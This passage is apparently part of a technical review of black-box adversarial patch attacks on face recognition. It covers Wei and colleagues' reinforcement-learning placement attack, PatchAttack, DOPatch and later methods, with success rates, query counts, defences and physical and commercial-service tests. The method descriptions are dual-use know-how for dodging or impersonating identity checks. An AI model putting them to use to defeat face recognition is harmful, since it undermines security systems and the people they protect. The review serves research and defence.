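1. The program draws column 20 and row 60, which had a probability of 0.0003.
2. The softmax of the three averages gives mean weights of 0.307, 0.415 and 0.278. The program draws 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28.
3. It draws a step size of 0.07, which had a probability of 6%.
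4. It computes a pattern for that position with those weights and that step size.
5. It submits the altered face to FaceNet. The similarity to the true person is now 0.62, so the reward is 1 − 0.62, or 0.38.

(The example takes 0.01 as the standard deviation of the bell curves. The paper calls this number the variance, in which case the weights would vary about ten times as much.)

After five such draws, the agent updates its policy with REINFORCE, the same rule as in PatchAttack. For the bell curves, the rule pushes each mean towards the drawn weight, and the push is stronger when the reward is higher or the weight is further from the mean. In the example, ArcFace50's weight was slightly below its mean, so this draw pushes that mean down a little and the other two up.

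The attack stops when it succeeds or after 50 rounds. Each round uses five samples, so the attack makes at most 250 queries per face. As in PatchAttack, the agent starts from random parameters for each new picture.

### Eleven queries instead of 1,204

Wei and colleagues adapted PatchAttack to faces and compared it with their own attack on three networks. The last column below is an estimate of how many queries their attack used per success, including queries from failed attacks and assuming that each failure used all 250.

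| Victim and goal | PatchAttack success | PatchAttack queries | Wei and colleagues' success | Wei and colleagues' queries | With failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, dodging | 94.54% | 1,204 | 96.65% | 11 | 20 |
| ArcFace50, dodging | 65.44% | 1,566 | 72.09% | 27 | 124 |
| CosFace50, dodging | 61.43% | 1,632 | 62.50% | 23 | 173 |
| FaceNet, impersonation | 68.95% | 2,389 | 72.83% | 27 | 120 |
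| ArcFace50, impersonation | 44.00% | 3,324 | 49.50% | 36 | 291 |
| CosFace50, impersonation | 35.56% | 3,878 | 40.08% | 77 | 451 |

The newer attack succeeded on an average of 65.6% of faces across the six settings, compared with 61.6% for PatchAttack. This difference is consistent but small, and the newer attack mainly improves on PatchAttack by needing fewer queries.

The published query counts cover only successful attacks, which makes a method with a low query cap and many failures look more efficient than it is. Even if queries spent on failures are counted for the newer attack but not for PatchAttack, the newer attack needs about 9 to 61 times fewer queries per success. In most settings the saving is closer to tenfold or twentyfold than to the hundredfold suggested by the published counts of 11 and 1,204 queries.

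The paper also tested four other attacks on the same three networks:

| Attack | What it searches for | Average success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAP | pattern, on surrogates only | 42.1% | 0 |
| ZO-AdaMM | pattern, by querying the victim | 46.8% | 2,624 |
| *Adversarial Sticker* | position | 39.0% | 519 |
| Location Optimization | pattern and position in turn | 55.1% | 2,028 |
| PatchAttack | texture and position | 61.6% | 2,332 |
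| Wei and colleagues | position and surrogate settings | 65.6% | 34 |

The averages give each of the six settings equal weight. All three attacks that vary both content and position did better than the three that vary only one, which supports Wei and colleagues' view that both matter. PatchAttack came second, although it was designed for a different task.

It is hard to tell whether PatchAttack performed as well as it could have here, because the paper doesn't report how the texture dictionary for faces was made, how many patches were allowed or what the query limit was. Yang and colleagues' method sorts the photographs of each class into 30 groups, but most people in LFW have only one photograph, so the dictionary for faces must have been made in some other way.

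### Where the saving comes from

Wei and colleagues call the comparison fair because the victim was never among the surrogates, which rules out the most obvious unfair advantage. But the surrogates are trained for the same task as the victim, and the attack can run them thousands of times without querying the victim. PatchAttack has to query the victim to learn which textures work on faces. Using surrogates is realistic, since an attacker can easily download face-recognition networks, but it means the comparison reflects access to those networks as well as the skill of the two agents.

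The choice of surrogates has a large effect on dodging success:

| Surrogates | FaceNet | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet only | – | 16.89% | 11.47% |
| ArcFace34 only | 84.97% | 57.28% | 23.61% |
| ArcFace50 only | 89.37% | – | 33.45% |
| CosFace50 only | 85.91% | 60.51% | – |
| Three together | 96.65% | 72.09% | 62.50% |
| None (PatchAttack) | 94.54% | 65.44% | 61.43% |

With only one surrogate, the attack did worse than PatchAttack on every network, for impersonation as well. With FaceNet as the only surrogate, it rarely worked. So its higher success rate depends on having several surrogates, at least one of which resembles the victim. ArcFace50 and CosFace50, for example, share the same basic architecture.

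The agent had little time to learn. A typical dodging attack on FaceNet succeeded after eleven queries, or just over two rounds of five samples. The agent drew the first five samples before it had learned anything, so it had made only one or two small updates by the time the attack succeeded. Even in the slowest setting, impersonation on CosFace50, successful attacks averaged about 15 rounds.

The updates also look weak. The paper mentions no baseline, and the rewards are nearly always positive, so each update makes all five samples more likely, including the bad ones. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, a low baseline, which has the same effect, could make an agent settle on a choice too early.

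The attacks that succeeded also usually did so early. On ArcFace50, successful dodging attacks averaged 27 queries, but the attack still failed on about 28% of faces after all 250. If every query had had the same chance of success on every face, the successful attacks would have averaged about 100 queries. Some faces are evidently harder to attack than others, and the agent seldom succeeded on the hard ones in the later rounds, when it should be at its best.

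An ablation, in which the researchers switched off parts of the method, supports the same conclusion. When the agent chose only the position, with equal weights and a fixed step size of 0.1, success averaged 69.80%. Letting it choose the weights raised this considerably, and letting it also choose the step size raised it a little more. The full method's dodging attacks averaged 76.0% success over the four public networks and 77.1% over the three in the comparison with PatchAttack. If the ablation also used dodging attacks, choosing the weights and step size added roughly seven percentage points. The number of queries stayed about the same throughout, so the saving in queries doesn't depend on learning the weights or the step size.

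The paper doesn't test random positions and weights with the same surrogates. On videos, random choices did almost as well as a learning agent when most placements worked. Dodging on FaceNet looks like another such case, since it took only 11 queries on average to succeed, though learning may matter more for impersonation.

### What more queries can buy

Giving the method a query budget closer to PatchAttack's is a better test of its strength. Wei and colleagues did this on FaceNet by using the finished patch as a starting point for zeroth-order optimization. This optimization estimates a gradient by slightly raising and lowering the values of selected pixels, submitting both versions and comparing the scores.

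The starting patch has to meet one extra condition. The second stage writes each colour value as $x = \frac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh\phi)$ and changes $\phi$, so that $x$ always stays between 0 and 1. But the slope of this curve is

$$\frac{dx}{d\phi} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tanh^2\phi\right)$$

which is 0.5 for a middle value and almost zero near either end. If a colour value starts close to 0 or 1, a small change in $\phi$ hardly alters the picture, and the queries reveal nothing. The first stage therefore gets a bonus for patterns with a steep slope, which means fewer extreme colours.

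| Attack on FaceNet | Dodging success | Queries | Impersonation success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and surrogates only | 96.65% | 11 | 72.83% | 27 |
| Zeroth-order from a random start | 65.79% | 1,972 | 50.52% | 2,874 |
| Both stages | 97.73% | 834 | 87.37% | 1,311 |
| PatchAttack | 94.54% | 1,204 | 68.95% | 2,389 |

The second stage was hardly worthwhile for dodging, but it raised impersonation success by 14.5 points. With both stages, the success rate for impersonation was 18 points higher than PatchAttack's, and the attack used a little over half as many queries. So the newer approach also clearly succeeds more often when the attacker can make many queries, at least on this network. The improvement comes from direct control over the pixels, which had also been the deciding factor for Patch-RS and for the stylised logos on videos.

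### Is PatchAttack really a two-step method?

Wei and colleagues say PatchAttack's performance is limited because it works in two steps and doesn't solve for texture and position simultaneously. That description fits the preparation, since PatchAttack builds its dictionary before the attack, but not the search. Yang and colleagues treat the choices of position, texture and where to crop the texture as one series of actions with one shared reward.

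PatchAttack's agent can coordinate its choices more closely than the U-Net can. It samples the position first, and its LSTM takes that position into account when choosing the texture, so the agent can learn to use one texture on the left and another on the right. The U-Net computes all its distributions before the program samples anything, so for a given face, the sampled weights and step size don't depend on the sampled position. The U-Net can learn which positions and which weights are good, but not that certain weights are good only in certain positions.

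The newer attack links pattern and position through the gradient calculation on the surrogates, which starts after the agent has chosen a position and shapes the pattern to the surrounding face. "Made to order" and "made in advance" would therefore describe the difference between the attacks better than "simultaneous" and "two-step". A patch cut from a dictionary can only suit its position as well as the best texture in that dictionary, whereas a computed patch can differ for every position and face.

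### Defences against the face attack

Wei and colleagues tested dodging against three defences designed to find the patch and repair the picture. Local Gradients Smoothing looks for sharp contrasts. DW, from a 2018 paper on digital watermarking, uses a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the answer. It looks for dense clusters of these pixels and blocks out that region. Februus finds the influential region with Grad-CAM, removes it and paints in a replacement.

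| Defence | FaceNet | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.65% | 72.09% | 62.50% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 95.64% | 64.52% | 56.82% |
| DW | 81.71% | 46.10% | 45.45% |
| Februus | 93.28% | 66.22% | 46.88% |

Local Gradients Smoothing did not effectively weaken the attack, but DW stopped more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on ArcFace50 and more than a quarter on CosFace50. The paper's conclusion that these defences can't effectively weaken the attack is therefore too strong for DW, though none of them made any of the networks safe.

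The paper's explanation is that these defences rely on a patch dominating the decision. In object classification, a patch often becomes the region that matters most, which makes it easier to detect. A face-recognition network uses many parts of the face at once, so when a patch changes the apparent shape of one feature, the network's attention remains spread over the face much as before. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that the patterns resemble facial features.

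Adversarial training was an even weaker defense. After the researchers retrained the networks on faces altered by the attack, dodging still succeeded on 93.96% of faces for FaceNet, 72.71% for ArcFace50 and 59.72% for CosFace50, almost the same as before. The same kind of training cut the success of GDPA, a white-box attack that produces pattern and position with one generator network, by 49 to 75 percentage points. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to position, because GDPA's patches stay on a few key features, whereas theirs can appear almost anywhere else on the face. The variety of patterns may also matter, since their attack computes a new pattern for every position and every set of weights.

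### Traffic signs, physical tests and a commercial service

To test whether the method works beyond faces, Wei and colleagues attacked NanoDet, a small detector that can run on a phone, using photographs of Chinese traffic signs. Two larger detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, served as surrogates. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68.57% of the signs with 36 queries, and the targeted attack on 45.62% with 45 queries. NanoDet still detected the signs but misclassified them. These rates are similar to those for faces, so the method isn't limited to face recognition. Wei and colleagues don't report how much of each sign the patch covered, and they didn't run PatchAttack on the same signs.

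Against the commercial face-recognition service, the digital attack succeeded on 52.19% of faces for dodging, using 46 queries, and on 37.56% for impersonation, using 91. Both rates were lower than those for most of the public networks. The paper attributes the drop to protective measures such as image compression, but the service may also resemble the surrogates less than the public networks do.

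In physical tests, the researchers recorded video and counted the share of frames in which the system gave the wrong name (or, for impersonation, the chosen one):

| Victim | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100% | 83.33% |
| ArcFace34 | 75.29% | 65.08% |
| CosFace50 | 61.95% | 46.71% |
| Commercial service | 33.16% | 25.23% |

The physical tests used only people on whom the digital attack had already succeeded, so these rates overstate how often the attack would work on a random person. Frames of one video also resemble each other, and the paper doesn't give the number of people. The attack was less reliable under less favourable conditions, with rates between 24% and 36% on FaceNet and ArcFace34 at the largest change of head angle.

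### Learning a map of positions beforehand

*Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) introduced DOPatch, the closest successor with a learned placement policy. Xingxing Wei is the first author of both papers. DOPatch keeps the pattern fixed, usually a cartoon sticker, and learns only its position and rotation. It is based on the observation that different face-recognition networks have similar weak spots. When the researchers tried every position on 100 faces, the regions where the patch worked on one network largely overlapped with those on others.

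DOPatch therefore trains a network on a surrogate before the attack. The network takes in a face and returns a probability distribution over placements, made up of five overlapping bell curves so that it can cover several separate regions. Its training objective is to maximise the average of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \lambda \ln p(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is a placement, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly it misleads the surrogate and $p$ is its probability. The second term rewards the network for keeping the distribution broad. Without it, the network could put all its probability on the single best position for the surrogate, which might not work on the victim.

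During the attack, DOPatch adjusts its distribution of placements to the victim model. It draws ten placements per round, for up to 50 rounds, and shifts the bell curves towards those that worked well. The researchers call this natural evolution strategies, which relies on the same identity as REINFORCE. DOPatch starts from a distribution learned on the surrogate model, whereas PatchAttack's agent must learn where to paste from scratch in each attack.

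Wei, Ruan and colleagues included a control that the 2022 paper lacks, which draws placements at random from the surrogate's distribution without learning from the victim. The table gives dodging success and queries for LFW faces, with FaceNet as the surrogate:

| Victim | *Adversarial Sticker* | Random draws | DOPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 31.3% (2,950) | 36.6% (1,783) | 61.9% (392) |
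| MobileFaceNet | 65.9% (801) | 83.4% (239) | 96.2% (71) |
| ArcFace | 43.7% (1,743) | 28.1% (2,617) | 53.2% (571) |
| CosFace | 61.6% (920) | 35.7% (1,863) | 65.5% (371) |

Learning from the victim raised the success rate by 13 to 30 percentage points over random draws, even though the random draws seem to have been allowed more queries. This is some of the best evidence that a learned placement policy helps. But the benefit was much smaller on CelebA, where the same four networks showed anything from a 1.3-point loss to a 5.5-point gain. Random draws already succeeded on 64% to 92% of those faces, so learning mainly saved queries.

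These query counts can't be compared directly with those in the 2022 paper, because they are almost certainly the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. The table lists 571 queries for ArcFace, but DOPatch has a limit of 500 per face, so the figure can't be a plain average per face. In one test against a hardened network, only 0.8% of the attacks by a variant of DOPatch succeeded, and the listed count was 62,018. Multiplying the two gives about 496 queries per face, just under the limit.

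The results for *Adversarial Sticker* confirm that the 2022 paper left failed attacks out of its query counts. Both papers report the same success rates for it in face identification, such as 48.8% on FaceNet. For FaceNet, however, the 2022 paper reports 408 queries and the later one 1,666. The two counts agree if each failed attack used about 1,200 queries. Under the same assumption, the two papers' counts for ArcFace and CosFace also agree to within about 2%.

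With failed attacks counted for both, DOPatch needed about 500 queries per success in face identification and succeeded on 56% to 61% of faces, while the 2022 attack needed an estimated 20 to 173 and succeeded on 63% to 97%. The 2022 attack's better results are unsurprising, because it can compute its pattern, while DOPatch can only move a sticker. This comparison is rough because Wei, Ruan and colleagues don't compare the two attacks, and they describe ArcFace and CosFace differently from the earlier paper.

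DOPatch also works on ordinary photographs. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.8% to 27.5%. The transformer ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy, falling from 78.2% to 61.4%. CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to free text, was also vulnerable, falling from 67.3% to 39.1%.

The learned distribution also helped with defence. The researchers trained FaceNet on faces with stickers placed according to the distribution, which they kept updating during training. This reduced DOPatch's success rate from 83.0% to 6.0% and *Adversarial Sticker*'s from 42.2% to 4.5%. Training with randomly placed stickers helped less, leaving DOPatch at 31.4%. The contrast with the failed adversarial training of 2022 suggests that a network can learn to ignore a familiar pattern wherever it appears, but has more trouble with patterns made for each attack. The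 paper doesn't test this explanation by running the 2022 attack on the hardened networks.

### Other attacks on face recognition since 2022

In *Omni-Angle Assault*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also use reinforcement learning, but their agent searches a large space of settings for a physical attack instead of choosing a patch's position. The attack uses ultraviolet light rather than a printed pattern. They report substantially higher success in black-box tests and greater robustness to the viewing angle. Their agent solves a different problem from PatchAttack's, so the result provides little evidence about learned placement on an image.

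Other recent attacks focus on the pattern. *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes impersonation patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It mixes compressed descriptions of the attacker's and target's faces, then adjusts the mixture based on the victim model's outputs. A fixed map of the face sets the patch's position. The paper reports an average improvement of 45.66% in success and about 40% fewer queries than the best earlier approach. The attack uses the victim model's embeddings, which contain more information than a list of names and scores. The paper also lists the 2022 attack among methods with low query efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with that attack's published averages of 11 to 77 queries on public networks.

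*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) also uses queries to optimise a patch, without learning a policy for placing it. The attack succeeded on 80.7% of LFW faces and 69.0% of CelebA faces against the network used to make the patch. An attack can therefore often succeed on faces without an agent that chooses the position, provided it controls the pattern well.
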